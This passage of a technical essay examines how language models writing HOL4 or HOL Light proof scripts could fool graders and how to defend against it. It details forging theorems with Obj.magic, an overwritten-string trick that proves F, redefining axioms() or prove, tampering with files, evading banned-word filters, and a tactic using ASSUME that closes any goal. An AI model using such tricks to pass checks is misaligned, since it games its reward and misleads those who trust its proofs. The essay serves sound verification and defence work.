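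Some newer benchmarks state such a rule explicitly. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which tests language models on HOL Light proofs about low-level code, gives any submission that uses `CHEAT_TAC` a separate verdict, "CHEATING".

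## What a model can do when it writes OCaml or Standard ML itself

DeepHOL chose from 41 tactics and TacticZero from nine, and even TacticToe could only reuse code that people had written. A language model can write a whole proof script, which in HOL4 and HOL Light is a computer program. If a grader (the program that decides whether a submission counts as a proof) runs the script at the toplevel, the script can call any function available there.

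### Why users have the whole language

HOL Light is a large OCaml program, and users extend it by writing more OCaml. Harrison's overview of the system gives the example of verification work at Intel, where engineers can program their own rules for tasks such as accumulating bounds on rounding errors. The kernel prevents a mistake in such a rule from producing a false theorem. HOL4 has the same design in Standard ML. According to HOL's guidebook for new users, the HOL4 prompt is the prompt of the underlying ML system, with HOL4 loaded as a library.

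The Flyspeck project made heavy use of this freedom. Adams counts about 280 scripts and 450,000 lines of code in its main part in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), and many of the scripts define new tactics between proofs. Thomas Hales, who led the project, divided the work into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Contributors could submit any OCaml file that added no axioms and stored the right theorem under an agreed name.

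A language model in training, much like a Flyspeck contributor, earns a reward for a file that passes a few checks. Adams, who had some involvement in Flyspeck, warns that a contributor who knew of a back door might be tempted to use it for money or recognition, though he does not suggest that any contributor cheated. An auditor should therefore assume malice instead of arguing that an accident is unlikely. This advice suits a trained model even better, because training reinforces whatever passes, whether or not the model has anything like intent.

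### What each kind of failure leaves behind

A script with full access can defeat a grader in five main ways, only some of which leave a trace in the records that HOL4 and HOL Light keep.

| What the script does | Trace in HOL4 | Trace in HOL Light | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a command such as `cheat`, `mk_thm` or `new_axiom` | An oracle tag or an axiom | An entry on the axiom list | Compare the record with what the task permits |
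| Gets around the type protection of `thm` | None | None | Block unsafe features, or recheck the proof elsewhere |
| Redefines `prove`, `axioms` or another function | None from the redefinition itself | None from the redefinition itself | Use copies saved before the script ran |
| Changes how the system reads or prints formulas | None | None | Parse the target first, then compare terms instead of text |
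| Alters stored files | Usually `DISK_THM`, as for any library theorem | None | Keep the files read-only and grade from a clean copy |

Assertion commands are the easiest to handle, because both systems record them. A HOL4 grader that runs free-form Standard ML should permit only the `DISK_THM` tag, since a script can tag any formula with the name of a trusted solver. A HOL Light grader should start a new session for each submission and check that the axiom list has not changed by the end. These checks work only if the script cannot forge a theorem or tamper with the checks.

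### Getting around the protection of thm

Harrison writes that a theorem's validity rests only on the primitive rules "(and of course the correctness of OCaml's type checking etc.)". The type checker stops ordinary code from building a `thm` directly, but OCaml has features that switch it off.

The best-known way to bypass OCaml's type checking is `Obj.magic`, which returns its argument unchanged but lets the compiler treat the result as a value of any type. A script can make an ordinary pair of a hypothesis list and a conclusion, apply `Obj.magic` to it, and use the result as a theorem. HOL Light keeps no record of this because no kernel function runs.

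Adams also shows how to prove a falsehood in older versions by changing the text of a name. OCaml used to let programs overwrite the characters in a string, and HOL Light stores the name of each logical constant as a string. The trick takes four steps:

1. The script takes the theorem ⊢ T and finds the string that holds the name of its constant, "T".
2. It overwrites this string with "F". The theorem refers to the same string, so it has now become ⊢ F.
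3. It applies the rule `EQ_MP`, which derives q from p = q and p, to ⊢ F = F and the altered theorem. The result is a new theorem ⊢ F, whose constant has its own copy of the name.
4. It changes the first string back to "T". The original theorem is ⊢ T again, and the new ⊢ F remains.

The kernel applies its rules correctly throughout. Afterwards the axiom list is unchanged, and the session contains no other sign of what happened.

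Current versions of OCaml block this route, at least for ordinary code. Strings became read-only by default in version 4.06, and OCaml 5 removed the option to make them writable. Harrison's installation guide recommends the read-only setting from version 4.02 onwards, but it also lists versions as old as 3.04 as working, so a grader should use one specified version. A script can still get write access to a string through standard library conversion functions with "unsafe" in their names, and `Obj.magic` still works too.

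A script can also disguise a value by saving it to a file and reading it back, which OCaml calls marshalling. The program reading the file declares the type it expects, and OCaml does not check the declaration, so a script could save a pair and read it back as a theorem. OCaml Security Team's *OSEC-2026-01* (2026), an advisory about a bug in marshalling, states that corrupt data should either cause a clean failure or yield a well-formed value. It excludes well-formed data of the wrong type, although the developers may address that later. The OCaml Security Team (2026) also lists an integer overflow in an array library among the flaws reported in the first half of the year. Such bugs sometimes let a program write to memory it should not touch, which might conceivably let it alter a theorem.

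Standard ML is safer than OCaml because, as Adams points out, it has neither arbitrary type casts nor mutable strings. But individual compilers can add unsafe functions, so anyone building a HOL4 grader has to check the compiler too.

Once a script has forged one theorem in this way, no test inside the same session is fully reliable, because the same technique can produce a HOL4 theorem with an empty tag or change the data that a test reads. Hiding the `Obj` module behind an empty module of the same name does little in OCaml, because a script can still reach the original as `Stdlib.Obj`. The dependable solution is to have a separate program recheck each inference.

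### Redefining the functions a grader calls

OCaml and Standard ML both let a user define a new function with the name of an existing one. Code compiled earlier keeps using the old function, while anything typed afterwards uses the new one. This is a normal feature that programmers rely on all the time.

Suppose a HOL Light grader runs a submission and then calls `axioms()` to check for new axioms. The submission could call `mk_thm` on the target statement, which adds a fourth axiom to the kernel's private list, and then define its own `axioms` that always returns the three standard ones. The grader would then call the submission's version and miss the addition. A submission could also define its own `prove` that returns the genuine theorem ⊢ T whatever its arguments. A grader that only tests whether `prove` finished without an error would count every call as a success.

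A grader can avoid both problems by storing the original functions in its own compiled code before it runs the submission. It can then fetch the submitted theorem and use the stored functions to compare the conclusion with the target, check for extra hypotheses and read the axiom list.

Adams describes a more ambitious version, in which the script replaces the whole kernel with one that has a new data type, also called `thm`, and doesn't restrict how theorems are built. A fake theorem of this type can print exactly like a real one. Passing it to the stored functions would expose it, because OCaml's type checker treats the old and new `thm` as different types. Adams considers this kind of overwriting essentially unavoidable in a system that users extend in the language it is written in, unless that language can protect important names. HOL Zero, Adams's small prover for checking proofs from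 other HOL systems, guards against mutable strings by copying them. Anyone who finds a flaw in it can claim a $100 bounty. In 2016, overwriting was the only remaining weakness that Adams knew of.

HOL4 saves theories to disk, which makes it easier to separate the submission from the checks. The grader can build the submission in one process and inspect the resulting theory in another, where the submission's version of `prove` does not exist. But the second process relies on the theory file, which a script with disk access could have written itself.

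Asking the model to write less also helps. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes the body of a Lean proof and perhaps some helper lemmas, while the surrounding program supplies the theorem statement and the definitions. A HOL Light grader could likewise accept a single tactic expression and place it inside its own call to `prove`. It would first have to parse the text to confirm that it is one expression, since otherwise the text could end the call early and define new functions. A single expression cannot rename anything in the grader's session, but it can still use `Obj.magic` or delete files while OCaml evaluates it.

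### Theorems that do not mean what they appear to mean

A script can print any text, including a line that looks exactly like HOL Light's report of a new theorem. A grader should therefore never rely on the session's output to decide whether a proof succeeded.

Even a real theorem can mislead when HOL Light prints it. Adams's example is `|- ?x. !y. y = x`, which seems to mean that some number x equals every number y. The theorem actually contains a single variable named `!y. y`, so it means only that some x equals that variable, which is trivially true. In the versions Adams examined, HOL Light also printed formulas without types. It is easy to prove that x = y for all x and y of a type with only one member, and the printed theorem would look as if it applied to numbers.

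Freek Wiedijk studied this problem in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), and Adams refers to that paper for similar examples from Isabelle, Coq and Mizar. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can read back every formula it prints and get the same formula. HOL Light fails this test on the formula with the odd variable name, because it would read the printed text as a statement about all y. HOL Zero prints formulas unambiguously, and *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016) explains how.

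A system could pass Wiedijk's test and still mislead a grader. HOL Light lets users change which constant a symbol refers to. If a script made `<` mean "less than or equal to" in both the parser and the printer, printing any formula and parsing the result would still give back the same formula, but `n < n` would be easy to prove. A grader that parsed its target statement after running this script would get the wrong statement and accept a correct proof of it.

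The grader should therefore parse the target before the script runs, keep the resulting term, and use a stored function to compare it with the theorem's conclusion. The comparison doesn't use printed output, so odd names and altered symbols can't affect it.

This protects a fixed statement whose definitions already exist. If the model also writes definitions, somebody has to read them. In a partial audit of Flyspeck, Adams started from the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture and looked up the definition of a packing, which is a set of points at least two units from one another, as the centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1 must be. A full audit would check every constant the statement depends on, including those for distance, balls and the size of a set. HOL Light's state lists the definitions of constants but not of types, so the reader has to find the type definitions in the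 scripts.

### Changing the files

Many coding agents can edit files and run commands. In HOL4, such an agent could add a false theorem to a stored theory, as in Slind's example, and the theorem would have the same `DISK_THM` tag as a proved one. A script that can call the kernel function `disk_thm` directly could create a theorem with this tag without editing a file.

HOL Light normally rebuilds its library from source, so an agent could alter the kernel's source instead. If the grader uses a saved session image to avoid the rebuild, the agent could also alter that image. The next session would then start with a modified system, but its axiom list would still contain only the usual three entries.

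An agent can also do damage by accident. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote proofs for Megalodon, another proof assistant. The agent had unrestricted use of tools inside bubblewrap, a Linux program that isolates a process from the rest of the machine. It did no serious harm, but it got confused several times about file names or the location of data, which convinced the project's author that the isolation was worthwhile.

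Isolation protects the computer, but an agent that can change the proof assistant's own files can still compromise the grading. The safest arrangement is to let the agent work in one container, copy out only its script, and grade the script in a second container with a clean installation. The script will still run with whatever access the second container allows, so this container should be disposable.

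### Searching scripts for forbidden words

The simplest way to enforce a rule such as *s2n-bignum-bench*'s ban on `CHEAT_TAC` is to search the script for the word. Lists of forbidden words are also common elsewhere. For example, the instructions to the model in *LLM2Cert* prohibit `sorry` and `admit`, Lean's placeholders for missing proofs, along with new axioms, unsafe code and imports.

A word search reliably finds direct calls. It also finds a simple change of name, because a script that defines `f` to be `mk_thm` has to contain `mk_thm` at least once. For a model that doesn't try to hide its gaps, this search is most of what a grader needs, and it takes almost no effort.

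Adams set readers a puzzle that shows how much a word search can miss. Adams took a real Flyspeck proof of a formula about sines and changed an exponent in the statement from 2 to 4, which made the statement false. HOL Light still accepted the proof after two small additions. These were a line that defined `x` as an ordinary OCaml value containing the number 0 and the formula x⁴ = x², and the entry `eval "x"` in a list of theorems for rewriting.

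Flyspeck's start-up files define `eval` in three lines. It runs a string as OCaml code and passes the result through `Obj.magic`. Adams's `x` has the same memory layout as a theorem with no hypotheses, because OCaml represents the number 0 and an empty list in the same way. The rewriting tactic therefore treated `x` as the theorem ⊢ x⁴ = x² and used it to turn the fourth power into a square.

The altered script does not contain `new_axiom`, `mk_thm`, `CHEAT_TAC` or `Obj.magic`, and running it adds nothing to the axiom list. A filter that also banned `eval` would catch it, but only someone who already knew about the function would think to ban that word. The filter would also flag more than 30 unrelated uses of the name `eval` in Flyspeck's scripts.

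A script has several other ways to avoid the listed words. It can load a second file that the grader did not search. It can join two halves of a forbidden name while it runs and evaluate the result as code. It can use marshalling to give a value a different type without mentioning `Obj`. An OCaml program can also declare the primitive behind `Obj.magic` under any name.

Longer lists of banned words reject more legitimate proofs. Banning `Obj.magic` throughout a project would exclude Flyspeck's start-up files, and banning file loading would exclude any proof that needs an extra library. A search for "cheat" would reject a script with a comment that no cheats remain. Word searches are useful for giving a model quick feedback, but the grader should not rely on them for its final decision.

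### Which values may count as theorems

Candle, a version of HOL Light with a machine-checked soundness proof, also restricts what users can type, and its restrictions do work. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains how Candle's developers decided what to forbid.

The developers first defined which values a session may contain. A theorem is acceptable if it has a derivation in the current logical context, meaning the types, constants and definitions in force. A list or other compound value is acceptable if everything inside it is. The kernel's functions are also acceptable, even when partially applied. The raw constructors for types, terms and theorems are unacceptable because they would let a user assemble a theorem from parts. References to the kernel's memory are unacceptable because they would let a user change its state. The developers then proved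 that if a session starts with only acceptable values, permitted code can never produce an unacceptable one.

Code is permitted if it passes the type checker, does not call the raw constructors, and does not mention the output channel that Candle reserves for the kernel. Users may still take theorems apart and write whatever tactics they like.

Like a word filter, this check examines the text of a program, but it succeeds for reasons that do not apply to HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, an ML dialect in which user code has no equivalent of `Obj.magic`. The check also applies to parsed code and covers everything that enters the session, including loaded files, whereas a word filter covers only the files it is run on.

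Abrahamsson deals with misleading output by giving the kernel its own printer. In Candle, as in HOL Light, users can install their own printing functions and print text that looks like a theorem, so the developers could prove nothing about ordinary output. The kernel's printer writes to the reserved channel, which user code cannot reach. Its output is hard to read but unambiguous, and a program can recover both the theorem and the definitions in force from it. A grader for Candle could read only this channel.

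### Language-model agents so far

Researchers have published little on language-model agents that write HOL4 or HOL Light proofs. Most work on language models that write formal proofs uses Lean, although *s2n-bignum-bench* tests them on HOL Light. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes three prominent families of provers, DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover, whose published results are all in Lean.

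The closest detailed account concerns Isabelle/HOL, which implements a variant of the same logic. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how two agents worked through a standard topology textbook in March and early April 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 first wrote the definitions and theorem statements, often with `sorry`, Isabelle's counterpart of `cheat`, in place of a proof. Claude Opus 4.6 then filled in the proofs, reducing the uses of `sorry` from 51 to zero. A loop repeated the same instruction to each agent whenever it stopped, and a person occasionally stepped in to redirect the agents or correct misbehaviour.

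A `sorry` count of zero is good evidence that the agents left no openly marked gaps, but weaker evidence against the other failures, which do not involve `sorry`. Those failures are probably less likely in Isabelle than in HOL Light, because people usually write Isabelle proofs in a dedicated proof language, Isar, instead of ML. However, Isar allows embedded ML code.

There is no documented case of a language model cheating in HOL4 or HOL Light by any of these methods. According to the September 2026 essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately found all the Lean soundness bugs it reported or whether its models discovered some of them while reward hacking. The lack of HOL cases is not very reassuring, since few agents have worked in these two systems and a forged theorem would leave no trace in the records a grader normally checks.

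## Rechecking a proof outside the environment that produced it

Once a script has tampered with a session, that session cannot be used to check its own theorems. A search program that only counts subgoals cannot distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. Both problems are easier to catch if a separate process runs the proof again, and HOList's developers wrote a checker that does this.

### How HOList's checker replays a proof

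The earliest version of the checker worked through the server's `VerifyProof` request, so anyone who used it also had to trust the server. Its replacement bypasses the server. Markus Rabe explained that the team did not want to trust its Python code or the interface, and said that the new checker gives the same guarantees as HOL Light, apart from a few lines of OCaml that do the bookkeeping. It works like this:

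1. The checker takes the logs of the proofs that DeepHOL found and translates each one into OCaml code.
2. HOL Light runs its library from the beginning, in the original order, and every theorem passes through the kernel.
3. When HOL Light reaches a theorem that DeepHOL has also proved, it runs the new proof at that point instead of the human one.
4. The checker inspects the theorem that comes back. It must have no hypotheses, and its conclusion must be the original statement up to the names of bound variables, so ∀x. x = x and ∀y. y = y count as the same.

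Running each proof in its original place saves effort and also ensures that it can cite only theorems that already exist. A proof that relies on a later theorem, or on the one it is meant to prove, therefore fails without any special rule about premise order. A proof that cites a statement a client registered without proof also fails, because that statement does not exist in this session.

According to Szegedy, the checker could handle only theorems from the existing library, because these have an original position to return to. It could not check a lemma that an agent had invented or a false goal that someone had added as a trap.

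HOL Light has to run the whole library whether the checker is testing one new proof or several thousand. Adding another proof to a batch therefore takes little extra computation, while checking proofs one at a time would waste a lot of it.

### Why a completed run does not clear every proof

Occasionally a new proof fails in the checker. Szegedy explained in August 2020 that the checker then uses the human proof of that theorem instead and continues.

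This fallback is sensible because later theorems in the library depend on earlier ones. Without it, one failed proof would cause many sound proofs after it to fail for lack of a premise. With the human proof in place, the checker can test each new proof separately.

But this substitution also means that the run can finish successfully however bad the new proofs are. Suppose DeepHOL has produced proofs of 1,000 theorems, 30 of them unsound. The checker rejects those 30, substitutes the human proofs, and finishes the library. The final session contains the same theorems as it would if all 1,000 proofs had passed or all had failed, so it shows only that the library's theorems have proofs, which was already known.

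The user can't learn anything about DeepHOL without a record of which proof produced each theorem. A training program should exclude every proof that triggered the fallback from its examples. Some of these proofs will have failed for harmless reasons, such as a difference between HOL Light's interactive and batch modes, but losing a few good examples is better than keeping bad ones.

### An acceptance test

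The test below is a synthesis. It combines the conditions in HOList's checker with those in two newer benchmarks and with the records that HOL4 and HOL Light keep. A grader accepts a proof only if every applicable condition holds:

1. The proof runs in a new process, from an installation that the prover could not alter.
2. The grader supplies the statement, and parses it before any submitted code runs.
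3. The run returns a theorem whose conclusion is that statement, up to the names of bound variables.
4. The theorem has no hypotheses.
5. In HOL4, the theorem has only permitted oracle tags, and the theories it builds on contain no added axioms.
6. In HOL Light, `axioms()` returns the same list after the proof as before it.

HOL4 needs both halves of its condition because `new_axiom` leaves no oracle tag. For HOL Light, comparing the list of axioms before and after the proof is more flexible than allowing only the three standard axioms, and *s2n-bignum-bench* depends on this. Its 2,284 problems come from a library of cryptographic code. The file that sets up each problem replaces the proofs of earlier results with `CHEAT_TAC` so that the model cannot read them. The list is therefore likely to contain extra axioms before the model's proof starts, and the grader checks only that the proof adds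 none.

The four cases below each fail the test, but for different reasons:

| Case | Result of the rerun | Why the test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that uses a cheated lemma | The right theorem, with no hypotheses | HOL4 shows the tag `cheat`; HOL Light's axiom list has grown |
| A proof that adds an axiom | The right theorem, with no hypotheses | HOL4's theory contains an added axiom; HOL Light's axiom list has grown |
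| A HOList proof that cites a false registered premise | No theorem | The premise does not exist in the new process |
| A proof of F with `SUBST1_TAC` | F = T ⊢ F | The theorem has a hypothesis |

Rechecking catches the cheated lemma only if the submission includes it. If the prover submits the main proof alone, the proof still fails, because the lemma is missing from the new process. Registering the false premise again with `mk_thm` to make the replay more convenient would bring the falsehood back, but it would also lengthen the axiom list.

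The proof with `SUBST1_TAC` comes closest to passing, failing only the condition on hypotheses. Anyone can make its premise with `ASSUME`, so the proof still runs in a new process, and neither system records an unproved assertion.

A model that can write OCaml doesn't need `SUBST1_TAC` for this trick. The following expression is a tactic that closes every goal:

```
fun (asl,w) -> ACCEPT_TAC (ASSUME w) (asl,w)
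```

Here w is the conclusion of the goal. The tactic assumes w, which gives the theorem w ⊢ w, and uses that theorem as the proof. HOL Light's `prove` function accepts and returns this theorem because `prove` doesn't check for extra hypotheses.

This tactic would also pass the integrity checks that *s2n-bignum-bench* describes. Its grader compares `axioms()` before and after, looks for forbidden tactics, and uses an OCaml parser to confirm that the answer is a single expression. The tactic adds no axiom, uses no forbidden name and is one expression. The description does not mention checking hypotheses, though the grading code may well do so. A grader can catch such a tactic by checking that the theorem's hypothesis list is empty, or by wrapping the submitted tactic in `VALID`, which would reject it.

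There is no sign that any model has used this trick on the benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model used in the benchmark's first experiments, solved only 4.4% of the problems at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. A tactic that closes every goal would have produced much higher rates.

The Lean community has developed a similar test. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark that asks language models to prove conjectures, lets each agent work in one container and compiles its proof in another with a clean copy of Lean. A program called SafeVerify then replays the compiled proof through a fresh kernel and checks that the target theorem has the right name and statement and depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An older tool, lean4checker, also replays proofs through the kernel but does not check that they prove the target, so a grader that used it alone could accept a sound proof of a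 different theorem.

### Repeating the inferences in a clean HOL Light session

The acceptance test is strong enough for a prover such as DeepHOL, which chooses tactics from a fixed list. It is weaker for a model that writes OCaml, because the submitted code and the test run in the same process. If the code uses `Obj.magic` to forge a theorem, that theorem can have the right conclusion and no hypotheses, and the axiom list can remain unchanged.

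HOLTrace, a set of tools for HOL Light, separates the inferences from the code that requested them. HOLTrace's *Intro* (2025) recommends running an untrusted script in a temporary virtual machine (a simulated computer) while HOLTrace records the session. The user then copies out the record, called a trace, and verifies it outside the virtual machine. A malicious script can take over the virtual machine and write anything in the trace, but it "cannot fool the verification".

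It cannot do so because the verifier treats the trace as a list of steps to try, not as evidence. No kernel inference produced the forged theorem, so the script would have to contain made-up steps, and a clean kernel would reject any that broke its rules. Overwriting the name "T" with "F" fails for the same reason. It relied on a theorem changing between two inferences, and in the clean session ⊢ T stays ⊢ T.

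According to HOLTrace (2025), its main verification command, `holtrace_restore`, checks that:

- the HOL Light kernel accepts every type, term and inference in the trace;
- the resulting theorems match the statements in the trace;
- any theorem that shares a name with one in HOL Light's own list of named theorems also matches it;
- every axiom in the trace is already on the clean session's axiom list;
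- every definition of a constant or a type is already in the clean session.

The conditions on definitions protect the meaning of the result. Without them, a script could define its own constant, give it a misleading name, and prove something easy about it. HOL Light's kernel has no list of type definitions, so HOLTrace keeps its own.

A proof that legitimately needs a new definition will fail these checks. HOLTrace's `holtrace_restore_allownew` variant adds new definitions to the session, but it also adds new axioms. A grader that used it without checking the axiom list would accept F asserted as an axiom. It is safer to review the definitions, load them into the clean session by hand, and then run the strict command.

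The grader must also fetch the required theorem from the restored session and compare it with the target. A trace that passes contains only properly derived theorems, but the target may not be one of them, which is the same gap that lean4checker leaves in Lean.

Verification takes little enough time and memory for regular use. The trace of HOL Light's core library takes up 37.6 MB after HOLTrace removes unneeded steps. On the developers' test machine, HOLTrace restored it in 49 or 61 seconds, depending on the installation option, with about 400 MB of extra memory. A faster variant took 24 or 28 seconds. It runs the same inferences but does not compare the results with the statements in the trace.

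HOLTrace also includes two experimental verifiers that do not use HOL Light. The one written in C checks the same trace in 1.43 seconds, about 34 times as fast as the quicker `holtrace_restore` run. But according to its documentation, it probably has bugs that let it accept false theorems, and it may not be safe to run on untrusted files. It could be run inside a virtual machine as a quick filter, with HOL Light's kernel used for the final check.

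HOLTrace's *ML REPL* (2025) describes another tool, for people who want to read the inferences, that turns a trace into OCaml commands that call the kernel. The core library's trace becomes a 252 MB file, and OCaml's parser crashes after about 9 MB of it, so the tool is practical only for short proofs.

A grader should stick to one version of HOLTrace, because the treatment of axioms is still changing. HOLTrace's *Download* (2026) lists a release from 22 November 2026 that includes a patch by John Harrison that lets users override the axiom lines in a trace. The developers had not yet tested the patch in HOLTrace.

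### Candle's soundness theorem

HOLTrace still relies on HOL Light's kernel, on OCaml, and on the code that reads the trace. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, replaces much of this trust with a proof. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* reports a proof in HOL4 that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof covers the machine code that runs, not only the source code.

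Candle's proof builds on earlier work showing that the kernel's rules are sound, meaning that they derive only statements that are true under a mathematical definition of what the logic's formulas mean. Abrahamsson and colleagues then proved that user code can make a theorem only by calling the kernel. The usual argument for this in a system like HOL Light relies on the programming language's type system. Candle's proof instead uses a set of explicit restrictions on programs, so it would still hold if the type checker had a flaw. The verified CakeML compiler extends the result to machine code.

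The guarantee covers only what Candle sends through its reserved output channel. A user sends a theorem there by calling `Kernel.print_thm`. A grader has to read the logical context in this output as well as the theorem, because a script may have added F as an axiom. F then follows from the context, and a sound prover can print it. Candle prevents forgery, but the acceptance test still has to check for added axioms and hypotheses.

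The soundness theorem also rests on assumptions. HOL4 checked it, so a bug in HOL4's kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. The theorem uses a definition of truth from set theory and assumes that a suitable set theory is consistent. The proof relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and the real processor and operating system have to behave as the proof assumes. The function that writes the kernel's output is ordinary C code, which users can edit. These are much smaller worries than `Obj.magic`, and a submitted script has no obvious way to exploit them.

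Candle reads the same kind of OCaml syntax as HOL Light, but Abrahamsson and colleagues had to change some HOL Light scripts to make them run. So a model trained on HOL Light may write correct proofs that Candle rejects for reasons unrelated to logic.

Abrahamsson also built a verified checker for OpenTheory, a file format in which several HOL provers can store their proofs. The checker reads a proof file, passes each inference to Candle's kernel, and reports whether the proof is valid. Like HOLTrace, it never runs the original script. Its soundness proof extends to machine code, as Candle's does. It is a good option for an environment that can export its proofs in this format.

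### Translating proofs to Rocq

Another approach is to recheck the proof in a system with a different logic and kernel. The program hol2dk translates HOL Light proofs for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. A bug in HOL Light's kernel is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rocq, so Rocq would probably reject the translated proof of a false theorem that HOL Light had accepted.

HOL Light's logic is classical, so every statement is either true or false, but Rocq does not assume this. Proofs translated from HOL Light to Rocq therefore depend on extra axioms, and a grader needs a list of the ones it permits. An axiom from `mk_thm` would appear as an additional axiom in the translated proof.

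A translated theorem is initially about copies of HOL Light's definitions. For example, HOL Light defines its own natural numbers, which differ from Rocq's. Someone has to prove that the two versions correspond before the theorem can be applied to Rocq's numbers. OCaml's *package hol2dk* page describes a release in which the developers had done this for the natural numbers and various functions on them. The release made 448 lemmas available to Rocq users, a small part of HOL Light's library.

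Matching definitions this way is slow, but unlike the other methods, it tests whether a definition means what its name suggests. If a HOL Light definition of "less than" really meant "less than or equal to", a clean kernel would accept every proof that used it, but an attempt to prove that it matched Rocq's definition would fail.

Translation is too elaborate for routine checks in a training environment. It makes more sense for a few important theorems whose reliability should not depend on a single kernel.

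### Checking during training or only at the end

HOList's developers rarely ran their checker because it added complexity, and Szegedy wrote that the team did not want to rely on it "during normal use". The outside researcher who could not build the checker also thought it was unnecessary for training an agent.

Checking all the proofs at the end is reasonable if the only purpose is to report an accurate score, since the failures can be subtracted before the figure is published. But by then the prover has already learned from the proofs that failed the check.

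The training loop that Bansal and colleagues describe would spread an unsound step quickly. A fixed share of every training batch comes from the latest rounds, so that the network learns from new discoveries promptly. Older examples stay in a separate pool and are still used for training. The next round uses the updated network, which is now more likely to choose the unsound step.

If an unsound step works on 1% of theorems, it would close about 20 of the 2,000 that DeepHOL attempts in the first round. After 50 rounds, the training loop would have collected about 1,000 false successes, even if the network never learned to use the step more often. In practice it would learn to, and it might also stop searching for genuine proofs of the theorems that the step can close. A final check would expose the false proofs, but the network would still tend to use the step.

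Bansal and colleagues let a new training run start from proofs that an earlier prover had found, so the new prover could learn the same habit from any unchecked proofs among them.

The figures in the HOList paper suggest that checking every round would have needed little extra computing power. If each of the 2,000 attempts used its full 300 seconds, a round would take 10 minutes on 1,000 processor cores, or 10,000 core-minutes. Running the checker once on a single core would take up to 20 minutes to load the libraries, about 0.2% of that total, plus the time to run the new proofs. This estimate is rough, and real rounds would be shorter because many attempts finish early. It is still consistent with Szegedy's explanation, which was about complexity rather than computing power.

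The delay is more awkward, because the results for one round would arrive a couple of rounds later. The loop could hold back each round's examples until the checker had checked them. The network would then learn from slightly older proofs, which seems a minor drawback.

Checking a random sample is another way to save effort. If 2% of the proofs in a round are unsound, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. But sampling saves very little with HOList's checker, because the library has to run however many proofs are checked.

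TacticToe reconstructs each proof in HOL4 in less than half a second on average, so it can easily check the tag and hypotheses of every one. *s2n-bignum-bench* reports that HOL Light takes several hours to check some of the benchmark's largest proofs. But a model that writes a whole script gets no credit until HOL Light has run it, so this time is unavoidable. The remaining conditions of the acceptance test add almost nothing to it.

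A sensible arrangement applies the acceptance test before giving any reward and uses HOLTrace or Candle only for final results and occasional samples during training. The stronger check should not affect the reward, because training pushes a prover towards whatever passes the test that decides its reward, including proofs that pass only because of a mistake in that test. A separate check can reveal that this has happened.

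### A sound proof of the wrong statement

All these methods check a proof against a formal statement, so they cannot detect a statement that does not express what its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. HOL4 and HOL Light also count 0 as a natural number, so the same mistake is possible there.

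This mistake is fairly harmless, since no sound system will prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy are worse. If the theorem were restricted to positive numbers but accidentally included the condition c < a, it would be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would exceed cⁿ. A prover could find a short proof that would pass the acceptance test, HOLTrace, Candle and a translation to Rocq.

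A related problem is that the formal proof accompanying a paper may not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Someone who knew only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily assume that its main theorem was the conjecture.

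The remedy is to read the statement, but that can take a long time. The statement of Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups (the exceptional cases in the classification).

HOList and TacticZero largely avoid this problem because their goals come from libraries that people wrote and have used for years. It becomes serious when a machine-learning model writes the statements or definitions as well as the proofs. Even when people write the statements, their meaning can depend on something outside the logic. The theorems in *s2n-bignum-bench* are about machine code running on a formal model of a processor, and no proof checker can confirm that the processor model matches the chip.
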